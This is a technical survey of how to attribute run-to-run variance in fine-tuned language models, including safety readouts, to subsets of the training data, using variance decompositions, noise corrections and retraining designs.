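# Attributing run-to-run variance in fine-tuned models to subsets of the training data

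## What it means to attribute differences between runs to training data

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training for a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. A developer starts from a saved set of weights, called a checkpoint, and trains on a smaller collection of examples, typically requests paired with the answers the developer wants. Two runs (complete fine-tunings) with the same checkpoint, examples and settings will generally produce models that behave differently, because each run involves chance. The training code shuffles the examples into small batches and updates the weights after each batch, so the order of the data differs between runs. Often the code also adds new weights and sets them to random starting values, a step called initialization. LoRA, a widely used method, trains only small added matrices without changing the original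 weights. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) names batch order and initialization as the two main ways the seed affects a fine-tuned model.

Which sources of randomness a seed controls depends on the code. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text as input, used three seeds per configuration. According to its appendix, the seed set the initial weights but was not passed to the shuffling routine, so all three runs used the same data order. The spread between those runs therefore excludes any variation that changing the order would have added.

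To compare runs, the developer needs a readout, which is a single number measured on each finished model, such as the share of harmful requests it answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two ordinary instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and tested every resulting model on 440 unsafe instructions. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes over the data, the share of requests fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A developer with a limit of 0.78 would have released one of these models and held back the other. Some of a gap like this can be evaluation noise, since Fraser and colleagues used randomly sampled answers in some of their tests, but the scores also differed when they turned sampling off.

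Run-to-run variance depends on what is measured, since the same runs can agree on one measure and differ widely on another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed all reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but the share of answers missing the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found that seeds affect both total scores and individual predictions, so two runs with equal totals may still get different items wrong.

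*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) already reported sizable variance between trials that differed only in their seeds, especially on small datasets. Repeated runs are expensive, and many evaluations still omit them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning dataset without repeating runs under different seeds, for lack of compute. Its uncertainty intervals reflect only the evaluation data, so they do not show how much a second run of any combination would differ from the first.

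Suppose one run passes a safety test and another that differs only in its random seed fails. The natural units to inspect are subsets, which are named parts of the training data, such as a source, a topic or a cluster of similar examples, that a developer can remove or change as a whole. Most data attribution, the field that traces model behavior to training examples, would estimate how the average readout changes when a subset is removed. Here the target is the variance of the readout across seeds, and "which data caused the difference?" can mean at least three different questions.

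### Presence, sampling and timing

The presence question is which subset of a fixed dataset makes the outcome vary more from seed to seed by being there. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) pose it in almost these words in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, as part of a formal framework discussed later under gradient estimates. In a small image classifier, they found training examples whose removal changed the variance substantially but the mean very little.

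Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) give the clearest example of such a subset in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 50 seeds for every mix of data. Every training question fitted two rules, a shortcut (move the first auxiliary verb) and the rule of English grammar (move the main one). On test sentences where the rules gave different answers, a model following the grammar scored 100% and a model using the shortcut scored 0%. The training data also contained statements to copy. Some had a clause in the middle, which favors the grammatical rule, and others had it at the end, which favors the shortcut. When one type dominated, the models usually settled on the matching rule. With a mixture, for instance 10% of the shortcut-favoring type, the stable runs split into a cluster near 100% and another near 0%, and more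 runs failed to settle. On ordinary test sentences, where both rules work, every model scored perfectly. The experiment used toy models and a synthetic grammar, and involved no fine-tuning, but it shows that the composition of the training data can determine whether the seed matters.

The sampling question is how much of the variance comes from the draw of each subset. It arises when the dataset changes between runs, as it does for a team that draws a fresh sample from each source or regenerates its synthetic examples every time. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give a coarse answer for whole pretraining corpora. They measured how often each of 150 models failed to refuse harmful requests. The models came from 25 corpora, with three pretraining runs per corpus and two separate rounds of safety training per pretraining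 run. The choice of corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in the failure rate, the pretraining run within a corpus for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. The interval on the 49% is wide, from 12% to 70%. The analysis also treats each corpus as a block, so it doesn't show which parts of a corpus contributed to the variance.

The timing question is whether, with the dataset again held fixed, the point at which a subset's examples appeared in each run explains why the runs differ. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on the same data become distinguishable by their output when only the order differs. Order also mattered in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), where two models saw the same safety text and the same web text late in pretraining, but in opposite orders. The model that saw the safety text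 last kept more of its refusals through later training.

But that experiment deliberately moved a whole block of data, which changes its timing far more than a random shuffle does. If a subset has 1,000 examples scattered at random through a run, their average position varies between seeds by only about 1% of the run's length. Timing is a more plausible explanation when the subset is very small, or when a short stretch of training counts for much more than the rest. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, found evidence of such uneven influence. They estimated the effect of deleting an example from the step at which one run used it. For a 410-million-parameter model in pretraining, the estimates were high in a brief opening phase (under 4% of training), low for a long middle stretch, and high again towards the end. Of 1,000 scattered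 examples, about 40 would fall in that opening phase, give or take six, a relative variation of about 15%. It is unclear whether this is enough to determine the result of a safety readout in a fine-tuned model.

### The law of total variance

A standard identity in probability keeps these questions apart. Write Y for the readout and D for the dataset. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|D)] + Var(E[Y|D]).

Var(Y|D) is the variance over seeds among runs on one dataset, and E[Y|D] is the average readout of those runs. By the identity, the variance over all runs on all datasets equals the average variance within a dataset plus the variance of the dataset averages. In the results of Chang and colleagues, where D is the corpus, the variance of the corpus averages is the 49% and the average variance within a corpus is the remaining 51%.

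The sampling question concerns the second term, Var(E[Y|D]), and how to divide it among the subsets that make up D. With a single fixed dataset d that term is zero, and all the variance left is Var(Y|D=d). The presence question compares this quantity at two datasets, d and d without the subset; the change from one to the other is the subset's variance effect. The timing question never leaves d. Let T stand for the positions of the subset's examples in the training order, and apply the identity once more:

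Var(Y|D=d) = E[Var(Y|T, D=d)] + Var(E[Y|T, D=d]).

A subset's timing explains only the last term. A subset can therefore have a large effect on variance that its timing does not explain at all. This can happen, for instance, if the initial values of the new weights determine how a model responds to the subset.

The variance between runs on the same data, Var(Y|D), is a function of the dataset and may well change when a subset is removed. This is consistent with *MAGIC*, in which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) split the error of any attribution method into a part that a better method could reduce and a part due to training randomness, which they call "unattributable" to data. The random part is unattributable in the sense that two runs on the same data differ, so no function of the data can predict which of them will score higher. To avoid this randomness, they fix the seed and ask how one specific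 model would have turned out on other data. This gives the effect of a subset within a single run, but the subset's effect on variance depends on how such effects differ between runs.

### Why a variance effect needs the seed

A subset that raises the readout by 4 percentage points in every run has a large mean effect but does not change the variance, because it shifts all the runs equally. A subset that raises the readout by 4 points in half the runs and lowers it by 4 in the other half, independently of everything else, has a mean effect of zero, so an attribution method aimed at the mean would rank it as harmless. Yet it adds 16, the square of 4, to the variance. If the other sources of chance produce a variance of 16, the subset doubles the variance and raises the standard deviation from 4 points to about 5.7.

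For the general case, let Y₀ be the readout of a run without the subset and let τ be the amount by which the subset changes it in that run. Then

Var(Y₀ + τ) = Var(Y₀) + Var(τ) + 2 Cov(Y₀, τ).

If τ is the same for every seed, the last two terms vanish. So a subset can have a variance effect only if its effect on the readout depends on the seed. Statisticians would call this an interaction between data and seed. Medical researchers have long used the same logic. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* that a treatment that helps every patient equally leaves the variance of outcomes equal in the treated and untreated groups, so a difference in variance is a sign that patients respond differently.

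The example includes the words "independently of everything else" because of the covariance term. Suppose that without the subset, half the runs are 2 points above the average and half are 2 points below, a variance of 4. A subset that lowers the high runs by 2 and raises the low ones by 2 removes the variance. Mills and colleagues describe a milder case, a trial of online therapy for depression, in which the standard deviation of symptom scores was 11.2 with therapy and 13.5 without, apparently because the therapy helped the worst affected most (the evidence from that single trial was weak). If the subset instead lowers the high runs by 4 and raises the low ones by 4, the two halves change places and the variance is still 4, although every run has moved. An unchanged variance therefore doesn't prove that the subset affects every run equally. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the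 treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, met this problem in 169 trials where the spread was almost identical with drug and placebo. In their simulations, widely varying drug effects were compatible with that result only if a patient's response to placebo was strongly correlated with the drug's effect on that patient.

A data effect could plausibly change sign with the seed. There is some evidence that data effects depend on the seed. *f-INE* (2025) found large discrepancies in the influence score of the same training example (an estimate of what its removal would do) when only the shuffle changed. A sign change would also occur if outcomes fell on one side or the other of a threshold. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes pretrained models that differ only in their seeds and either solve a task reliably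 or fail it entirely. If a subset brings runs close to such a threshold, small differences in initialization or data order could send them to opposite sides, which is roughly what Qin and colleagues saw. This remains a conjecture for large fine-tuned language models.

Whether a subset of the training data appears to change the variance between runs can depend on the scale used. Many safety readouts are percentages, which have less room to vary near 0 or 100. Suppose two runs answer 50% and 60% of harmful requests, and a subset of refusal examples divides the odds of answering by 20 in both. The rates fall to about 5% and 7%, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2, even though the subset changed the odds by the same factor in each run. Mills and colleagues warn of this for any outcome whose variance changes with its mean, so a claim about a variance effect should state the scale.

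### What "30% of the variance" could mean

The percentage of variance that a subset causes, such as 30% for one subset and 10% for another, has no unique value until the developer specifies the comparison. The table below uses the two subsets from the earlier example, with everything else contributing a variance of 16. In the second row, the replacement data has its own seed-dependent effect of plus or minus 2 points, which adds 4 to the variance.

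| Comparison | Subset that adds 4 in every run | Subset that adds or subtracts 4 depending on the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subset | Variance stays at 16 | Variance falls from 32 to 16 (down 50%) |
| Replace it with other data | Variance rises from 16 to 20 (up 25%) | Variance falls from 32 to 20 (down 37.5%) |
| Redraw: include it in each run by a coin flip | Total 20, of which the draw explains 4 (20%) | Total 24, of which the draw explains none |

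Removing the steady subset leaves the variance unchanged, yet the subset explains a fifth of the variance when its inclusion is random. Removing the erratic subset halves the variance, but whether a run includes it explains none of the variance. The figures in the last row also depend on the sampling scheme. If nine runs in ten include the steady subset, its share drops from 20% to about 8%. Published experiments also differ in the comparison they make. Qin and colleagues kept the number of copied statements constant as they varied the mix, so their result describes the effect of replacing one type of sentence with another. Removing sentences outright might have given a different answer.

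The same ambiguity appears in measurements of the seed's components. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models with both initialization and data order varying, five with only the initialization varying and five with only the order varying. The standard deviations of the loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072, respectively. By the squares of these figures, varying only the order produces about 77% of the full variance, whereas fixing the order removes only about 14% of it. Both percentages are rough with five models per condition, but they differ mostly because they define the order's share differently. Either source alone produces nearly the whole spread, so removing one has little effect while the other remains. Subsets of training data can overlap in the same way, and their separate shares then need not add up to 100%.

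## Measuring the spread and separating its sources

Before looking for the data responsible for a spread, a developer has to check that training produces one. If ten runs get ten different scores, some of the difference may come from the test, which uses a limited number of prompts and may sample the model's answers at random. When the two sources are independent, their variances add:

measured variance = variance due to training + evaluation noise.

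### Subtracting evaluation noise

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 20% of harmful requests on average, and a developer tests each of ten runs on its own random draw of 500 prompts. The number of requests answered follows a binomial distribution, so each score has a sampling standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, their variance is 9. Sampling noise accounts for 3.2 of that, and the remaining 5.8 comes from differences in training, which have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, the runs may not differ at all.

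Skipping this step can make a subset appear to affect the variance due to training when it doesn't. Binomial noise depends on the average, so removing a subset that shifts the average readout from 20% to 50% raises the noise variance from 3.2 to 5.0, even if the variance due to training stays the same.

Most developers test every run on the same prompts, and then the binomial formula subtracts too much. A prompt that every run answers, or every run refuses, adds nothing to the differences between runs. Let qᵢ be the share of runs that answer prompt i, out of n prompts. If a run's answer to one prompt revealed nothing about its answers to the others, the variance between runs would be

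(1/n²) Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ),

and this is the amount to subtract. Take 500 prompts of which every run answers 50, no run answers 350, and half the runs answer each of the other 100. The average is still 20%, but the noise variance is 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a measured standard deviation of 1.7 points (a variance of 2.9), the binomial formula would leave nothing for training. The correct subtraction leaves 1.9, a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

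Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proved that this difference, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance the runs would show on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. It equals the average covariance between pairs of prompts, so it measures how far a run that answers one harmful request is also more likely to answer another. The formula also removes the noise from sampled answers, provided the model samples its answers to different prompts independently. It assumes that the prompts are independent draws as well. A run that answers one of ten paraphrases of a request will tend to answer the others, and the formula would count that correlation as variance from training, so such a group should count as a single prompt. With few runs the estimate can be negative, which means only that the runs show no detectable spread.

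A developer can measure the noise from sampled answers separately by testing one finished model several times. Fraser and colleagues tested a base model and its fine-tuned versions five times each, and the scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned versions. The base model's noise is therefore a poor substitute for a direct measurement of the fine-tuned model's noise.

Jordan devised the correction to find out whether some random seeds produce better models than others. Across 60,000 trainings of a small image classifier, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, which the correction reduced to 0.033. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set beat the average by just 0.02 points on the other half, so their advantage barely carried over to new images. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each. The correction reduced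 the standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.21 points for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one, whose training was unstable.

Large corrected spreads also appeared when the test data differed in kind from the training data. For 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches. A safety test of a model fine-tuned on everyday instructions is arguably closer to the sketch case, which would make a small spread on the fine-tuning task weak evidence of a small spread in safety.

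### Spreads in safety and other readouts

Fraser and colleagues found harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 with two seeds, a gap that could be due to chance. With 440 prompts and rates near 0.78, binomial noise has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so five identical models tested on separate prompts would show a gap of 9 points or more about 1% of the time. But this gap was the largest among 40 groups of five models (two base models, two datasets, five training lengths and two ways of generating answers), and chance alone could produce a gap that large somewhere among 40 groups up to a third of the time. However, all the models answered the same 440 prompts, so the true noise was smaller than the binomial figure and chance is a less likely explanation. Jordan's formula could show whether chance explains the gap, but it requires the results for each prompt.

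Some safety failures appear with one seed but not another. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Only 2 of the 12 open models tested showed it consistently across seeds. For the others, a study with a single run per model could have reported either result.

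*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test for three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model. The seed controlled both the data order and the initialization of the LoRA matrices. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and evaluation noise cannot explain most of it. The paper puts the sampling error of a 1,000-question test at plus or minus 3.4 points. If that is the usual 95% interval, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and subtracting its variance leaves a standard deviation of about 4.0. However, an estimate from three runs is imprecise, and the paper's own interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

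The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training recipe in the project. In one comparison, training on 15,607 examples selected for well-structured reasoning led to a score of 69.5, while training on the same number picked at random led to 69.0. The only accuracy effect that held up was a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training, based on 15 separately trained models.

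Other traits hardly changed across the three seeds. The typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, which is better evidence of stability than the constant share of Greek, because that share was already at its maximum. Most of the weakest run's deficit in the score came from logic questions, where it scored 35.6 and the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. A developer whose readout combines several parts should therefore measure the spread of each part before looking for its cause in the data.

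### Varying one source at a time, then crossing them

Runs on the same fine-tuning data can differ in starting checkpoint, initial values of new weights, data order and hardware behavior. Redrawing the data pool adds another source, which the next section covers. To vary these independently, the training code needs a separate seed for each random choice. Logging the first few batches shows whether the data order changes or stays fixed.

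Hardware contributes to run-to-run variance because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. Training can amplify these differences. Chang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that runs diverge even when every seed is fixed. A developer can measure the effect by repeating one run several times with the same seeds.

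Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, made this comparison for image generators trained from scratch. They scored the models by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. Their training runs could vary in initialization, data order and the noise added at every step. They trained 25 models with all three varying and scored each on ten separate sets of images, which let them separate evaluation noise (standard deviation 0.137) from differences between models. They then varied one source at a time.

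| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the score | Variance, relative to varying everything |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 100% |
| Noise added during training | 0.336 | 59% |
| Initialization | 0.294 | 45% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 25% |
| Hardware only | 0.047 | 1% |

Hardware alone typically made the weights differ between runs by 5 to 6% of their overall size, but the score barely changed. The score may change more in a fine-tuned language model whose readout is close to a threshold, so the control is worth repeating on such a model.

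The shares for added noise, initialization and data order sum to 129%. An excess of this kind arises when the sources interact. Consider just two, initialization and order, and write the variance of the readout as

Var(Y) = V_I + V_O + V_IO.

Here V_I is the variance across initializations after averaging the readout over all orders, V_O is the variance across orders after averaging over all initializations, and V_IO is the part that depends on the particular combination of initialization and order. Varying only the order gives V_O + V_IO on average, and varying only the initialization gives V_I + V_IO, so adding the two counts V_IO twice. Measuring how much the variance falls when each source is fixed omits V_IO, because fixing the initialization removes only V_I and fixing the order removes only V_O.

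These are averages over many possible fixed values, and any single value may be atypical. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) reported an early case of this in a language model that learned a task from examples in its prompt. Changing the order of the examples while holding everything else at one setting produced a standard deviation of 3.014, higher than the 2.244 measured when all sources varied.

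A crossed design solves both problems. The developer chooses several initializations and several orders, trains a run for every combination, and arranges the scores in a grid with one row per initialization and one column per order. The variance of the row averages estimates V_I, and the variance of the column averages estimates V_O. Both estimates include some of the remaining variance, which the developer has to subtract. In a ten-by-ten grid with a remaining variance of 16, the row averages would have a variance of 1.6 even if initialization had no effect of its own. With one run per combination, the estimate of V_IO also includes hardware and evaluation noise, but the developer can measure that noise by repeating a few combinations.

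In a classic example, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* fine-tuned BERT with every combination of 25 initializations and 25 data orders on each of three small datasets. The standard deviation of scores on a paraphrase recognition test, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.061 overall. It averaged 0.058 with the initialization fixed and 0.059 with the order fixed. Squaring these figures gives variances, which show that initialization alone accounts for roughly 10% of the total variance and order alone for roughly 6%. The other 84% or so depends on how the two combine, or on noise that the grid cannot separate from that effect.

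Crossing also gives an upper limit on the variance that the timing of any subset's examples can explain by itself. That timing is part of the data order, so the limit is V_O, which would be about 6% in the BERT example. Timing could still matter in combination with particular initializations.

### How much depends on the starting checkpoint

A developer who always fine-tunes the same checkpoint can leave pretraining out of the calculation. If the checkpoint changes, for example to a new version of the base model, pretraining may account for most of the spread.

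Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how the pretraining seed affects generalization after fine-tuning. They pretrained a six-layer model with 278 different seeds on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles, using questions in which all the cities lay in the Americas or all lay elsewhere, and tested it on questions that mixed the two groups. The models' final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 278 models, 216 scored no higher than 0.205, the level below which Yang and Park count a model as not generalizing at all.

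To compare the effects of the checkpoint and the fine-tuning seed, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of these models with 14 data orders each. The checkpoint explained 89.9% of the variance. However, they had picked the seven to cover the full range of scores, and one came from the top group, which contains only 3 of the 278 models. Picking extremes inflates the checkpoint's share because it increases the variance between checkpoints but not within them. A random sample of 43 models, with ten fine-tuning seeds each, is a better guide to the whole population. In that sample, the checkpoint explained 73.6% of the variance, and the standard deviation was 0.036 between checkpoints and 0.021 within them.

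Even the lower figure is an average over very different checkpoints. For each of the two worst models in the group of seven, the scores from 14 fine-tuning seeds were within 0.05 of each other. For one model in the middle group, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.31, so the fine-tuning seed determined whether that model generalized. A developer who starts from such a checkpoint has a large spread to explain, whatever the average share is.

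Fine-tuning data may also affect the 73.6% of the variance attributed to the checkpoint. A subset of this data might amplify or erase differences between the models left over from pretraining, in which case removing that subset would change the variance between checkpoints.

Yang and Park also separated the two parts of the pretraining seed by pretraining a model for each combination of ten initializations and ten data orders. A seed's original score was almost unrelated to the average score of its initialization with the other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or of its data order with the other initializations (0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, while the two seeds it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25. Yang and Park take these results as evidence that initialization and data order interact, but caution that each combination had only one pretraining run. The correlations are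 also imprecise, because with ten seeds a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from zero.

Yang and Park have more limited evidence from real language models. Pythia, a family of small open models, includes ten pretraining runs at each of several sizes. Yang and Park fine-tuned the model from each run once and tested whether it could combine two facts it had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the models with 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million. The test covered 160 fictional people. If it had one question per person, binomial noise alone would spread the scores of ten equally capable models over 11 or 12 points on average, which is about the range of the smaller models. The 24-point range of the larger models is harder to explain by noise alone.

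### Why the individual runs need a plot

A standard deviation describes a spread well when the runs form a single cluster around their average. Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 13 tasks with five seeds each, report standard deviations from 0.07 to 18.2 points (they call these variances, but their formula takes the square root). The largest is for a yes-or-no test of whether one sentence follows from another, on which average accuracy was 69.6%. Five runs spaced evenly from 44% to 95% would produce about that average and standard deviation, but so would three runs at 84.5% and two at 47%, close to what guessing would achieve. In the second case, the developer would want to know why two runs failed to learn when the other three agree. A plot with one dot per run distinguishes the two cases.

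Runs can split into two clusters with some data mixtures and not with others. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to random values, then continued training it on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% multiple-choice data, most models scored near zero because they did not produce answers in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around that level or higher.

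These models started from a pretrained checkpoint, so the result is closer to ordinary fine-tuning than Qin and colleagues' toy grammar experiments are. But resetting two layers adds far more randomness than most fine-tuning does. Also, a larger Qwen model formed two clusters only at much lower shares of multiple-choice data.

With two clusters, the variance depends mainly on how the runs divide between them. If a share p of the runs falls in the upper cluster and the clusters are Δ points apart, the variance is

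p(1 − p)Δ² + the average variance within a cluster.

Suppose runs fall into two very tight clusters 40 points apart. If they split evenly, the standard deviation is 20 points, and no run is near the average. If removing a subset of the training data puts 90% of runs in the upper cluster, the standard deviation falls to 12 points and the average rises by 16, but the clusters themselves don't move. The clearest summary is that removing the subset cut a run's chance of landing in the lower cluster from 50% to 10%. Reporting only the effects on the mean and variance would hide this.

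Some apparent clusters come from the scoring method. If a test gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, a small difference between models can become a large difference in score. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, and the two clusters remained. A dip test, which measures how far a set of values departs from the closest distribution with a single peak, gave a p-value below 0.001. The dip test has little power with five or ten runs, so small experiments have to rely mostly on the plot. Training loss is no substitute for test performance, since it formed one smooth cluster across the same 80 seeds.

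Rare failures are harder to detect. If one run in 20 scores 40 points below the rest, the failures alone produce a standard deviation of 8.7 points. But a set of five runs has a 77% chance of containing no failure, and the procedure would then look stable. In Dufour and colleagues' experiments, changing only the data order produced mostly similar scores and a few much worse ones, so those few runs account for most of the 0.221 in the table. Some of the BERT runs in the 25-by-25 grids also failed and almost always predicted the most common label. Dropping such runs after seeing the results would remove part of the spread that the developer set out to explain. It is safer to set a rule for failed runs in advance and to report the failure rate alongside the standard deviation of the successful runs.

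## Choosing data subsets and designing the retraining runs

If runs differ by more than evaluation noise, a developer can look for the cause by retraining on altered data and measuring the spread again. The possible findings depend on how the developer divides the data into subsets and which subsets each run includes.

### Ways to divide the data

The simplest division is by source, with one subset per vendor, website or generation script. The labels already exist, and a developer can act on the result by dropping a source. But if removing one vendor's examples halves the variance, the developer can't tell from the experiment whether the cause was their subject matter, style, length or errors.

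Dividing the data by topic separates subject matter from origin. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimated how much each example contributed at successive stages of pretraining, then sorted the examples by topic. In models with 160 million parameters, science and technology made up a growing share of the examples that contributed least. In models with 410 million, that share started high and then fell. The patterns were broadly the same across three seeds at each size, which suggests that topics are a reasonable way to divide the data. However, stable contributions are better evidence about a topic's mean effect than about its effect on variance.

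The developer can also convert each example into a vector with an embedding model and group nearby vectors. Clustering can find groups that nobody thought to label, and it usually puts paraphrases in the same subset. But similar examples can affect training differently. In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) selected pretraining text by its word-level similarity to a target task, and the resulting models did not consistently beat models trained on random text. A cluster may therefore combine examples with opposite effects, which partly cancel when the developer removes them together.

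A developer with a specific suspicion can ask a judge model to label every example, for instance by whether it contains a refusal. This tests the suspicion directly, but it depends on accurate labels. If the judge misses a fifth of the refusals, removing the labeled ones leaves that fifth in the training data. Some properties that influence the model also don't show in the text, so a judge can't label them. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) covers cases where a model picks up a preference, such as a liking for dogs, from another model's output that never mentions it.

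Any of these divisions can hide an effect if it splits near-duplicates between subsets. Suppose 300 paraphrases of one refusal template make the runs split into two clusters, and each of three vendors supplied 100 of them. Removing any one vendor's data leaves 200 paraphrases, which may be enough to keep the variance high, and then none of the three would appear to contribute to it. To prevent this, the developer can group near-duplicates first and assign each group to a single subset, although the subsets will then no longer match the vendors exactly.

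### Designs for the retraining runs

The table compares the main designs for five subsets. The numbers of runs are illustrative.

| Design | Runs | What it estimates | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one subset at a time | 60 (ten seeds per dataset) | Variance effect with all other data present | Misses subsets that can replace each other |
| Full factorial | 64 (two seeds per combination) | Variance effect averaged over combinations of the other subsets | Combinations double with each added subset |
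| Half of the factorial | 32 (two seeds per combination) | The same average | Cannot separate some effects |
| Random combinations | Flexible (at least two seeds each) | An average over the combinations drawn | Less balanced than a factorial |
| Redraw one subset at a time | 50 (five draws, two seeds each) | Variance due to which examples were drawn | Does not show the effect of the subset's presence |
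| Regression on data order | No new runs | Variance due to when examples appeared | Misses most effects of presence |

Removing one subset at a time gives a developer the most direct evidence on whether to drop that subset. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for large models, used this design for single examples. It picked 50 of 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 seeds, it trained GPT-2 small once on all the data and once without each picked sequence, which took 2,550 runs. The paper averaged over seeds to obtain mean effects, but a developer can also use such runs to compute the variance across seeds with and without each example.

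The opposite approach is to train on one subset alone. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* ranked a dataset's examples by estimated influence, split the ranking into tenths, and did ten training runs on each tenth. This shows a subset's effect by itself, which may differ from its effect in the full mixture.

A two-level factorial design covers every combination of subsets, with each subset present or absent. Five subsets give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and every run contributes to the estimate for every subset. With two seeds per combination, 16 pairs of runs include a given subset and 16 do not, and each pair gives an estimate of the seed variance. Removing one subset at a time takes about as many runs but gives the equivalent of only nine pairs on each side of a comparison. However, the factorial estimate averages a subset's effect over all combinations of the others, including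 some that the developer would never use.

This average can differ greatly from the effect in one setting. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model's architecture and optimizer, not to its data. One change, an attention gate, lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline. Its average effect over combinations with the other changes was to raise the loss by 0.0018, within the margin of error.

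Sengupta halved the number of training runs by using only 16 of the 32 combinations, with two seeds each. This is a fractional factorial design, and it causes aliasing, which means that some effects cannot be separated. All 16 combinations had an odd number of changes switched on, so the settings of the other four changes determine whether the gate is on. The estimate of the gate's effect therefore includes any interaction among all four of those changes. Adding seeds makes the estimate more precise but does not separate the two effects. The same problem arises when the developer compares variances instead of averages.

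When the factors are data subsets, a factorial design also changes the size of the training set from run to run. Sengupta's half would give five datasets with one subset, ten with three and one with all five. A developer can reduce the relative differences in size by keeping a large core of data in every run and switching only the suspect subsets, or can fix the number of subsets in each run. *TCARD* (2026) constructs designs of the second kind and applies them to 21 prompts, each combining three of 15 candidate instructions. With equal-sized data subsets, such a design would keep the training set the same size, but removing one subset would always mean adding another, so the design could show only how each subset compares with the rest.

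### Training on random parts of the data

With dozens of subsets, it is easier to draw combinations at random. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with single examples. They drew random parts of a 50,000-image training set, each containing the same share of it, and trained a classifier from scratch on every part. The readout was the classifier's margin on a test image, which is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one. For each test image they fitted

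predicted readout = θ₀ + Σ θᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the part contained example i and 0 otherwise. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that most training examples do not matter for a given test image. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on parts with half of the data and 1.5 million on parts with a tenth. This was feasible because even a half-data model took only 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor.

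A developer who groups the data into 20 subsets needs far fewer runs, because there are only 20 weights to estimate instead of one for each of 50,000 examples. But each run has to include or exclude whole subsets. If it trained on a random half of the individual examples, it would contain about 500 of a 1,000-example subset, give or take 16, so no run would come close to leaving that subset out.

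The share of data each subset keeps also affects the estimates. As Ilyas and colleagues explain, redundant examples get little weight when each subset keeps most of the data, because enough similar ones remain. If ten examples are interchangeable, a random half omits all ten about once in 1,000 draws, whereas a random tenth omits them about a third of the time. Smaller subsets reveal the effects of larger groups, but the results describe training on much less data than the developer intends to use.

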